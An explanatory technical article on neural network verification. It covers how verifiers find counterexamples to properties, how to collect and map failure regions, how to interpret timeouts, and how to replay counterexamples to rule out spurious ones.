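# Counterexamples from neural network verification: how to analyse them and use them to improve the model

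## Properties, verifiers and counterexamples

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check the behaviour of trained neural networks. An engineer specifies a requirement and the set of inputs over which it must hold. For example, the requirement might be that faint noise in a photograph must not change the label a classifier gives it. A program called a verifier then tries to determine whether the network meets the requirement on every input in the set. If it finds an input on which the network fails, it returns that input as a counterexample.

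Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual reason for going beyond ordinary testing, which is that a test covers one input while the requirement applies to all of them. A proof settles the question for the property it covers, but after a counterexample somebody still has to find out whether the input could ever occur, whether the output is really wrong, what in the training data or the weights produced it, and how to change the network without making it worse at what it already did well.

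### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and applies a simple function to each component z of the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually omits it. A unit is active when its z is positive and inactive when its z is negative. In any region of the input space where the same units stay active, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a linear function. The whole function consists of many of these flat pieces joined at their edges.

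It is hard to tell what even a tiny network computes by reading its weights. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs and three hidden units. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other has the same layout but decimal weights, and it returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but three evaluations are not enough to tell how large its error can be on other inputs.

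A maintenance network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are sensor readings from a machine, each on a scale from 0 to 1: vibration v, temperature t and humidity h. The network computes a score

f = 0.3 − ReLU(v + t − 1) − 0.1h

and a score below 0 triggers an inspection. The ReLU unit stays at zero until vibration and temperature add up to more than 1, and from there on it pulls the score down. Humidity lowers the score slightly at all times. At the readings (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) the sum v + t − 1 is −0.2, the unit outputs 0, and f is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. No inspection follows.

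### Properties and margins

We can rarely write down in full what "correct" means for a network. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and if we had such a definition, we would hardly need the network. But we can write down narrower requirements, such as the one about faint noise. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a pair of an input set X and an output set Y. The network satisfies the property when its output lies in Y for every x in X. A counterexample is any x in X whose output falls outside Y.

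The most common input set is a perturbation box, which contains every input whose features are each within ε of their values in a chosen base input. For the maintenance network, a base input of (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) and ε = 0.3 give a box where vibration and temperature range from 0.1 to 0.7 and humidity from 0.2 to 0.8. The property is that f is at least 0 throughout this box, meaning that a machine that needs no inspection at the base readings should still need none after each reading has drifted by up to 0.3.

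A yes-or-no condition is awkward to search over, so verifiers work with a number instead. Boetius and colleagues call it a satisfaction function; the plainer name is margin. The margin m is a function of the network's output that is at least 0 when the property holds at that input and negative when the input breaks it. For the maintenance network the margin is simply f. For a classifier that should give class c, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use the score of class c minus the highest score among the other classes. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem:

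m* = min m(net(x)) over all x in X

and the property holds exactly when m* is at least 0.

In the maintenance network, the score never rises when a reading goes up, so its minimum over the box is at the top corner, (0.7, 0.7, 0.8). There f = 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.08 = −0.18, so the property fails. This corner is the most-violating counterexample, the input with the lowest margin in the input set. Every point in the box with v + t + 0.1h above 1.3 violates the property. These points form the failure region, which fills about 3 per cent of the box. The result depends on the box as well as the network. With ε = 0.2, the failure region would be empty, because the lowest score in that smaller box is 0.03.

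### SAT, UNSAT and timeout

A verifier's answers take their names from logic, and they can seem reversed at first because the query describes a violation of the property. In the notation of *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), the verifier searches for an x that meets the input condition and whose output does *not* meet the output condition. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an x exists and the verifier has found it. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalises the common file format for these queries, which lists the constraints on inputs and outputs that an assignment must satisfy.

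The remaining outcome is a timeout, where the verifier runs out of time without determining whether the property holds. Timeouts are hard to avoid because verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

The verifier alternates between bounding and case splitting. It first pushes the input ranges through the network to get a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, and if that bound is at least 0, the answer is UNSAT. For the maintenance network, v + t − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.4 and the lower bound on f is −0.18, which proves nothing yet, so the verifier splits on the ReLU. In the inactive case, f = 0.3 − 0.1h, which is never below 0.22 in the box, so that branch contains no counterexample. In the active case, f = 1.3 − v − t − 0.1h, which is linear, so a standard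 linear-programming solver can search for a point with f below 0. It finds one, such as (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), and the verifier returns SAT with that point. In a larger network, many ReLUs remain open at once. As Isac describes it, the verifier Marabou uses a linear solver to assign values to all units, then checks whether those values obey the ReLU equations. If they do, the input part of the assignment is the counterexample. If they do not, Marabou splits again. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the current version also measures how much an assignment violates the ReLU equations and tries to reduce that total to zero, and that it computes new bounds at every branch to rule out cases early.

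How much splitting this takes depends on how tight the bounds are. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and one layer computes their sum and their difference. Adding the two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that carries only ranges forward doesn't track that both results came from the same inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4. Better methods avoid this loss by keeping a linear formula in terms of the original inputs, but they use more memory. Some tools compute bounds and never split. They need less computation, and Boumazouza and colleagues rely on such bounds because exact methods quickly become intractable on realistic networks. But when the bounds are too loose, these tools can report only "unknown", and bounds by themselves supply no counterexample to study.

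### Verifiers and falsifiers

Boetius and colleagues use the word "verifier" only for a program that is certain to find a counterexample if one exists, given enough time. If a verifier completes its search without finding one, the property is therefore proven. A falsifier also searches for counterexamples, often much faster, but if it finds none, the property may still be false.

The standard falsifier is projected gradient descent. It starts from an input in the set, takes small steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and moves back to the nearest point of the set whenever a step leaves it. This can fail on the maintenance network. At the base input the ReLU is inactive, so small changes in vibration or temperature don't affect the score, and the gradient points only towards higher humidity. The search raises humidity to h = 0.8, reaches f = 0.22 and stops, although 3 per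 cent of the box violates the property. A search that started with v + t above 1 would go straight to the worst corner. Only about two in nine random starts meet that condition, which is why people run such attacks many times.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well falsifiers did in the field's annual competition. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples by gradient descent alone. It found 1,007 on the main set of queries, while the winning verifier found 1,182. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, samples it at evenly spread points and refines the most promising ones. It found 42 of the 47 violations on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. A falsifier is therefore often enough for collecting counterexamples, but a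 verifier is needed to find the violations it misses or to show that none are left.

Verifiers also differ in which counterexample they return. An early-exit verifier stops at the first violation it finds. For the maintenance network, that could be (0.7, 0.6, 0.5), where f is −0.05, a much milder failure than the one at the corner. An optimal verifier continues until it finds the most-violating counterexample. Early exit suits a competition, where one valid violation earns full points, but the counterexample it returns may be neither typical nor severe, so it is not enough on its own to characterise the failure region.

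### Test errors and counterfactual explanations

A test-set error is a labelled input, usually from real data, on which the network's output disagrees with the label. A counterexample requires only a property to violate, and it can be a point that no sensor ever recorded. A network can have counterexamples near many inputs that it labels correctly. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a set of hard queries to the 2026 competition, trained an image classifier to resist small perturbations and then checked it on 10,000 test images, allowing each colour value to move by up to 2 steps out of 255. The network labelled 83.54 per cent of the images correctly. The verifier proved the property for 66.04 per cent and timed out on 6.58 per cent. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so the timeouts should all fall among the correctly labelled images. That leaves roughly 11 per cent of the test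 images that count as successes in the accuracy score but have a counterexample within two steps.

A counterexample shows that the network and the property disagree, but the mistake may be in the property rather than the network. For example, a machine with vibration and temperature both at 0.7 may well need an inspection, in which case the property was too strict. When the margin is very close to zero, rounding errors in the verifier can make even the disagreement doubtful.

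Counterfactual explanations resemble counterexamples but serve a different purpose. A counterfactual is an input close to a given one for which the decision changes, and it shows what would have had to be different. For the machine at the base readings, raising all three by about 0.215 is just enough to trigger an inspection. A good counterfactual is as near as possible to the original input, while a counterexample can lie anywhere in the input set, and the most-violating one here is at the far edge of the box. A counterfactual also doesn't imply that the network has broken a requirement. Even a flawless classifier has counterfactuals, because its decision has to change somewhere.

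### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 competition, which had 8 teams, 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended track. In 2026, 11 teams competed, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of those queries, 1,182 as SAT and 1,982 as UNSAT. The verifier vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

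The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These are the winner's results on a selection of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | SAT | UNSAT | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 0 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 47 | 139 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 0 | 123 | 77 |
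| Traffic signs, binarised weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 33 | 127 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 38 | 139 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, on queries that changed anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, but it failed to settle more than a third of the queries on transformers some two thousand times smaller. Attention layers are harder to verify because they multiply variables together and use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The size of the input set also matters, since most ReLUs stay either active or inactive throughout a small box. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude queries that a simple bounding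 method could settle, so some of the percentages understate what the tools can do.

In the transformer row, a lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, though it decided only 49 of the 200 on CIFAR-100. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and the competition rejects a proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof could easily go undetected on this benchmark, so the winner's 123 is the safer figure.

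Memory is the other limit. The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors, and the network's weights and the matrices that describe the bounds must fit on a single processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds. They also completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier this way. Once case splitting began, however, most of the memory held the tuning parameters that the verifier keeps for each neuron, and spreading out the weights does little to reduce that memory.

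Current verifiers cannot handle most language models. The safeNLP networks are small classifiers that take in a sentence after a separate, larger language model has turned it into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks whether small perturbations can change the next token predicted by GPT-2, using the full 124-million-parameter model from 2019. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. Its bounds include a safety factor of 2.0, under which none of the 150 GPT-2 checks gave a false certificate; with a factor of 1.5 the rate had been 54 per cent. Because the factor is justified by trials, the certificates are useful evidence but weaker than an UNSAT result from a complete verifier. The models now in wide use are also far larger than GPT-2.

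## Writing the property and collecting its counterexamples

A property's input set determines what its counterexamples can look like. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows the problem with a set that is too wide. In one experiment, the verifier Marabou checked a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against a property that had to hold for every possible image. Marabou found violations, but many were random noise and none looked like an MNIST image. Such counterexamples are valid but almost useless, because nobody will give the network such images.

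The experiment then used an autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct real digits, to limit the property to images that resemble the training data. The new counterexamples were much easier to interpret. *VeriFlow* (2024) reports a similar result with a flow model, which estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution. Adding the flow model changed the counterexamples from noise that the classifier labelled with high confidence to odd-looking digits.

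But the second network can be wrong too. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out, somebody has to examine each counterexample to determine whether the classifier or the generative model failed. A failure of the generative model may still show where that model needs more training data. A proof of such a property also covers only the inputs that the generative model represents.

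### Where properties come from

Domain experts write most properties by hand. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) quotes one for a network that picks the resolution of streamed video: if the video downloads faster than it plays, the network should eventually stop choosing the lowest resolution. To check this, a verifier needs a number in place of "eventually". Jin and colleagues argue that hand-written properties also tend to leave large parts of the input space unchecked and can be wrong in edge cases.

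Their tool derives properties from labelled data instead. It trains a decision tree, which divides the input space into boxes, and accepts outputs within the range of labels in each box. A counterexample is then an input for which the network's output falls outside that range. The generated properties scored up to 53 per cent higher than hand-written ones on F1, a measure that combines accuracy with coverage. With 50,000 samples, a property's true accuracy should be at most 0.55 percentage points below its measured accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the error rate counts all samples, including those outside the box. A property that covers 1 per cent of the data and is wrong half the time still gets 99.5 per cent. The bound also assumes that the property was chosen before anyone saw the data, but the tool builds and assesses its properties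 on the same samples. An expert should therefore review these properties before anyone treats a violation as a fault.

Properties can also come from control theory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a set of actions mathematically proven safe for the physical system over unlimited time. The property is that the network always chooses an action from the envelope. A counterexample is a physical state and an action that has not been proven safe in this way. In one case from the paper, an aircraft had received an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then told it to descend at that rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

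### veriFIRE: from pixels to physical conditions

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear industrial example of property design. It describes how engineers from Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, and researchers at the Hebrew University verified a wildfire detector that the company is considering for use on aircraft. One network in the detector proposes suspicious regions in infrared video. A second network, the one they verified, receives a crop of 25 by 25 pixels from two consecutive frames and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold τ.

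The crop contains 1,250 pixel values. An ordinary perturbation box would let each of them vary separately, and a counterexample would be a speckled image that is hard to relate to any fire or sensor. Refaeli and colleagues wanted to check something more specific, namely that the score does not fall when a fire gets stronger. Their simulator creates training examples by adding a fire pattern t to the second frame of a real, fire-free recording b. Multiplying the pattern by a factor s makes the fire stronger, and the crop becomes b + s·t. This formula has the same form as a network layer with one input s, weights t and constant b. They placed this layer in front of the detector f, which gave them a network with a single input. The property is

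f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s from 1 to 2.

A counterexample is now one number with a physical meaning. For example, 1.4 could mean that a certain fire against a certain background gets a lower score when its strength is multiplied by 1.4.

The other property concerns blur. A distant fire covers less than one pixel, so its appearance depends mainly on how the sensor's optics spread its energy over neighbouring pixels, which varies slightly between individual sensors. The manufacturer supplied a function that takes the fire's position within the pixel (x and y) and a blur parameter σ, and returns a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which Refaeli and colleagues multiply by the fire's intensity I. Verifiers do not support the operations inside this function, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it, connected that network to the detector, and required the score to stay at or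 above τ for every combination of x, y, σ and I within their operating ranges.

They ran one query per background image for each property, using the verifier α,β-CROWN:

| | Monotonicity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that vary | 1 | 4 |
| SAT | 877 | 212 |
| UNSAT | 1,134 | 548 |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 |
| Mean time for SAT | 212 s | 44 s |
| Mean time for UNSAT | 237 s | 8,014 s |

Refaeli and colleagues report 1,698 blur queries in the description of the setup but 2,011 in the results. The three outcomes add up to 2,011. The reported mean time over all blur queries is 2,188 seconds, with every timeout counted as zero. If each query that timed out ran to the four-hour limit, the mean is about 3.1 hours.

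Some of the 877 monotonicity violations may not be missed fires, because the property compares the score with its value at the original intensity, not with the alert threshold. A drop from 0.95 to 0.94 would count as a violation even if τ were 0.5. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how large the drops were or how many of them crossed the threshold. An UNSAT answer shows only that the score never goes below its starting value, so the score may still rise and then fall again. A violation of the blur property, by contrast, means that the detector would miss a fire it ought to report, provided that the imitation network produced the right patch. That network's errors were below the sensor's noise level on validation data, but nobody has yet verified it over the whole parameter range. To check a single counterexample, an engineer can put its four numbers into the manufacturer's own function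 and run the detector on the result.

Refaeli and colleagues say that the counterexamples now go through root-cause analysis to find background textures and fire patterns that lead to failures, and that the findings guide data augmentation and retraining. They report no results from the analysis or the retraining. veriFIRE is therefore good evidence that engineers can collect counterexamples in physical terms for an industrial system, but it doesn't show that those counterexamples improved the detector.

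Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) also used this construction in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, a study of an Airbus prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people on the ground. They modelled a change in brightness as one extra input that adds the same amount to every pixel. Contrast was harder to model because it multiplies the pixel values by a factor, and verifiers typically handle only linear operations on the inputs. The team therefore had to fix the image and build a separate network for each one, and could not combine contrast with pixel noise in a single query. When a physical condition has no convenient formula, engineers can search a simulator instead.

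### From one counterexample to many

A single SAT answer gives one point of the failure region. The simplest way to get more is to run one query per data sample, as in veriFIRE. This gives at most one counterexample per sample, and each UNSAT answer proves only that its own sample has none within the range queried. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples and varies greatly with the property. The reported times imply about 126 processor hours for monotonicity. Blur took roughly 6,200 hours on graphics processors, four fifths of them on queries that ended undecided.

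Another option is to shrink ε until the violations stop. This works because the boxes are nested: a counterexample in a small box is also in every larger one, and a proof for a large box covers every smaller one. The maintenance network fails at ε = 0.3 and passes at ε = 0.2, so the limit lies in between. The verifier returns SAT at 0.25, SAT again at 0.225 and UNSAT at 0.2125. These three queries narrow the limit to a range 0.0125 wide, and each further query halves it. The search yields few counterexamples, but the last ones show where the network first fails as the readings drift from the base input.

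Elboher and colleagues applied the idea to two parameters at once, noise and brightness, with 30 combinations for each image. On such a grid, a staircase-shaped boundary separates the UNSAT combinations from the SAT ones. Their algorithm follows this boundary, moving to less noise after a SAT answer and to a wider brightness range after an UNSAT answer. It needed 13,231 calls to the verifier and inferred the other 59 per cent of the answers. The classifier was considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which is useful to know before examining individual images.

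To get several counterexamples from the same box, one can exclude those already found and run the verifier again. If the inputs can take only a limited number of values, excluding single points is enough, and the noise-analysis tool FANNet collects its counterexamples this way. With continuous inputs, one has to exclude a whole region around each counterexample. Otherwise, after the corner (0.7, 0.7, 0.8) of the maintenance box, the verifier could return (0.7, 0.7, 0.7999), and then another point just as close.

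*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier VERAPAK does this with boxes. VERAPAK keeps a queue of boxes whose status it does not know. When a box contains a known counterexample, VERAPAK cuts the box up, passes the piece with the counterexample to its verification routine and returns the other pieces to the queue. The number of pieces grows quickly, since cutting each of M features into d intervals gives d to the power M boxes. A box that straddles the edge of the failure region is neither wholly safe nor wholly unsafe, so the routine may keep returning "unknown" however small the box becomes, and without a limit the partitioning could continue forever. Davis and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that VERAPAK's partitioning stops even if every result is "unknown". In that case it stops when it exhausts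 a fixed computing budget, so some boxes along the edge can remain undecided.

ReLU networks allow an exact alternative because they are linear wherever the same units stay active. The violations that share a counterexample's active units therefore form a region with flat boundaries, which a few inequalities describe completely. In the maintenance network, every violation belongs to the active case, so one counterexample is enough to recover the entire failure region.

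Larger networks have many more pieces. Teuber and colleagues used this method on collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs, in scenarios where the other aircraft flies level. For one network, the first counterexample appeared after about two and a half minutes, and the full list of 49,428 regions took 5.45 hours. For another, the first took 1.39 hours and the full list of 5,259 regions took 3.66 hours. The method guarantees that the list contains every violation in the input set. But in the worst case the running time doubles with each additional ReLU, and 270 was the most they managed. The number of regions is also a poor measure of the number of distinct faults, since two neighbouring regions may differ in one ReLU and contain the same mistake.

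### Measuring and mapping the failure region

Random sampling takes less computation than any other way of estimating how large a failure region is. Each draw takes one evaluation of the network. In the maintenance example, the region fills about 3.2 per cent of the box, so uniform sampling needs about 32 draws on average to hit it. However, 32 draws will miss the region about 36 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit takes 94 draws. The number of draws needed rises as the region shrinks, and, as with any falsifier, a run without hits does not prove that the property holds.

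Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, compute the exact share of inputs that break the property, which they call the violation rate. Their algorithm gives the verifier two queries for each box, one for an input that breaks the property and one for an input that meets it. If the verifier finds only one kind, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it finds both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the queries on each half. To make sure this ends, they treat the inputs as decimals with a fixed number of digits. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Such long running times are unsurprising because they also proved that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

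The approximate method, CountingProVe, samples some violations and cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. To estimate the count for the whole box, it doubles the exact count once for every cut. It then multiplies this estimate by 2^(−β), with β = 0.02, so that on average it is slightly too low. A single run can still have up to a 98.6 per cent chance of overshooting the true rate, so the method takes the lowest result of 350 runs, which reduces that chance to below 1 per cent. The result is a lower bound on the violation rate, and counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

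Marzari and colleagues tried this on the ACAS Xu aircraft-advisory networks, with a property about a distant and much slower intruder. For one network, they put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent after four hours, while the exact count didn't finish within its 24-hour limit. A verifier may return SAT for two networks with very different violation rates, so the count helps in choosing between them, though it doesn't show where the violations are.

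A violation rate gives every input in the box equal weight, so it also differs from the probability of failure in use. If the three readings of the maintenance machine drift independently and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of a violation falls from 3.2 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute limits on such probabilities. They divide the input space into boxes and try to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower limit on the failure probability, and adding that of the undecided boxes gives an upper limit. At each step, the algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points close to the edge of the failure region and fits a tree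 to them to decide where to cut the box. These limits are proven, unlike those of CountingProVe, but they depend on the assumed distribution.

Preimage methods describe the region itself. The preimage of a set of outputs contains every input that leads to one of those outputs. *PREMAP* (2024) computes an under-approximation, which lies entirely inside the preimage, and an over-approximation, which contains all of it. If the chosen outputs are those that break the property, every point in the under-approximation is a counterexample, and the over-approximation contains every counterexample. The algorithm gets both from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute, and it splits the problem further where the bounds are loose. It can stop at any time and still return a valid but coarser approximation.

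Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, made preimage approximation fast enough for small images. They let a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels on a traffic sign take any colours, and mapped the patches that leave the classification unchanged. On a convolutional network, their under-approximation covered the target 90 per cent of the preimage within ten minutes in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier version. The bounds guarantee that every patch in the map leaves the classification unchanged, but the 90 per cent coverage is estimated from random samples.

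When analysing counterexamples, it is better to map the violations directly than to map the safe inputs and examine the remainder. In the maintenance example, almost 97 per cent of the box is safe, so a map that covers 90 per cent of the safe part leaves about 13 per cent of the box unmapped, which is four times the size of the failure region.

A map also has to be short enough to read. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that an earlier method based on a single decision tree could produce so many fragments that it ran out of memory. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains many trees on sampled inputs and collects the boxes in which every sample shows the behaviour of interest. It then draws fresh samples from each box and discards the box if any of them behaves differently. To be 99 per cent confident that at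 least 99 per cent of a box's volume is correct, one needs 459 samples without an exception (ln(0.01)/ln(0.99), rounded up). The boxes are easy to interpret because each one is a list of feature ranges, but they may contain some inputs that do not show that behaviour. That is acceptable when an expert is looking for a pattern, but a safety argument would need a method with proven boundaries.

### Why solver output is not a random sample

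A solver returns the counterexamples that its search reaches first, and the search order is unrelated to how often those inputs occur. Averages computed from a hundred counterexamples are therefore not reliable estimates for the model's failures in general.

The maintenance network shows how misleading this can be. A linear solver that minimises the score returns a corner of the box, with humidity at its maximum of 0.8, because raising humidity slightly lowers the score. The same happens in the box around any other base input for which the verifier returns its most-violating counterexample. About 40 per cent of the failure region has humidity below the base value of 0.5, but someone who looked only at these points would conclude that the failures happen in humid conditions.

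Different falsifiers bias the collection in different ways. The verifier *PEREGRiNN* (2020) begins by sampling the input set uniformly and can stop at the first violation, so it tends to find large failure regions first. Gradient attacks favour regions they can reach by following the gradient downhill. They can also miss counterexamples entirely. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks with planted counterexamples and ran strong attacks against them. 22 of the networks had at least seven planted counterexamples that none of the attacks found. A collection built from those attacks alone would omit these counterexamples, but because they were planted, they don't show how common hidden counterexamples are in ordinary networks.

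Randomising the solver helps only a little. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020), the general-purpose solver Z3 made some of its choices at random so that its counterexamples would look more like the training data. This made them more varied but did not guarantee a match, because the constraints on a counterexample differ from those on the training examples. Because exclusion forces each new point to lie away from the earlier ones, the collected points spread out evenly, even if most of the failure region is in one place.

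If the analysis needs a representative sample, the analyst has to draw it from a stated distribution. When failures are reasonably common, sampling the box and keeping the violations is enough. Collecting a hundred counterexamples for the maintenance network this way would take about 3,200 draws. For rarer failures, the analyst can first map the region where they occur and then sample inside it. Björklund and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling for a similar purpose. The procedure starts from a point inside a flat-sided region, picks a random direction, moves to a random position along that line and repeats. After enough steps, the points are spread uniformly. Solver output is still useful for showing that a failure exists and how severe it can be.

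### What timeouts tell

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier's case splitting as a tree in which every path must end in a proven case. When a query times out, some paths are still open. On those paths the lower bound on the margin is below zero, but the true margin may well be positive, so an open path is neither a counterexample nor good evidence that one exists.

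Leaving timeouts out of a failure rate can distort it badly. In the veriFIRE blur experiment, 212 of the 760 decided queries were SAT, or 28 per cent. Over all 2,011 queries, the rate would be 11 per cent if no timeout concealed a counterexample and 73 per cent if every timeout did. The SAT answers took 44 seconds on average, so the easy violations had probably appeared long before the four-hour limit, which suggests that the true rate is nearer 11 per cent. The planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* are a reason not to rely on this inference, because a long search can miss a small failure region.

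Refaeli and colleagues suggest that unresolved queries also expose weak areas of the model. Work by Björklund and colleagues gives this some indirect support. When they moved a patch across a speed-limit sign, the analysis had most difficulty around the first digit, which distinguishes that sign from other speed limits. They also combined each traffic sign with three unrelated images and ranked parts of the picture by how many patches changed the prediction, and then by how long the analysis took. This ranking located the sign almost as well as the best dedicated explanation method. A hard query may therefore indicate where a network is sensitive, but it may also result only from loose bounds or an unsuitable splitting strategy. Refaeli and colleagues use timeouts mainly to adjust the parameter ranges and the solver's settings.

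The most direct response to a timeout is to divide the range and run the verifier on each part. Halving the range of each of the four blur parameters gives 16 smaller queries. Some of these may be easy to prove, and the rest narrow down the conditions still in doubt. If this fails too, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) offers a weaker answer, which holds only at a stated confidence level. It uses sampling to tighten the bounds inside the network, and it gave safety information for competition queries that the leading verifiers had left undecided.

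## Checking that a counterexample is real and is a fault

A counterexample has to pass two checks before anyone looks for its cause. The violation must occur in the software that actually runs the network, and someone who knows the application must agree that the output is wrong. The first check takes little effort and can be automated, while the second takes longer.

### Spurious counterexamples

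A counterexample is spurious if the network meets the property when run on that input. One source of spurious counterexamples is over-approximation, in which many verifiers replace each ReLU with a simpler shape that contains every output of the unit and some impossible ones. In the maintenance network, z = v + t − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.4, and the usual shape allows any output from ReLU(z) up to the straight line (z + 0.8)/3. At the readings (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), z is 0, the real unit outputs 0 and f is 0.22. The approximation also allows an output of 0.267, which would lower f to −0.047. A tool that reported this point without running the network would report a violation that doesn't exist. A complete verifier rules this out by checking the ReLU equations, but only up to a tolerance.

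Solver tolerance can also produce false counterexamples. Linear solvers work with rounded numbers, so they allow constraints to be violated by a small amount, typically around one part in a million. A solver can therefore return a point where the true margin is slightly positive. It can also accept a ReLU output that is slightly wrong, and later layers may amplify that error.

The third source is floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. The result can depend on the order of the operations and on the number format. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example of each. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

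The same thing happens in the maintenance network at the readings (0.65, 0.6, 0.5). In exact arithmetic, f is 0 there, so the property holds. But two programs that both implement the formula correctly with 64-bit numbers can get different results. If the program subtracts the ReLU output before the humidity term, it gets about −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is below 0 and triggers an inspection. If it subtracts the humidity term first, it gets exactly 0 and triggers no inspection.

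### Replaying the input in the deployed software

The remedy for all three is to replay the counterexample by running the deployed software on that exact input and computing the margin from its output. The replay should use the same preprocessing, number format and hardware as the real system. If engineers compressed the network to 8-bit numbers for deployment, a replay on the original 32-bit version tests a different network. Where the verified model imitates part of the system, as veriFIRE's does with the sensor's blur, the replay should use the real part.

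The system must also be able to receive the input. Suppose the verifier returns (0.651, 0.6, 0.5) for the maintenance network, where f is −0.001. If the vibration sensor reports only two decimals, the nearest possible reading is 0.65, and the violation disappears at that value. Rounding can also remove a violation in a photograph whose pixels take only 256 brightness levels. The analyst should round the counterexample to values that the system can represent, check that it still lies in the input set and then recompute the margin.

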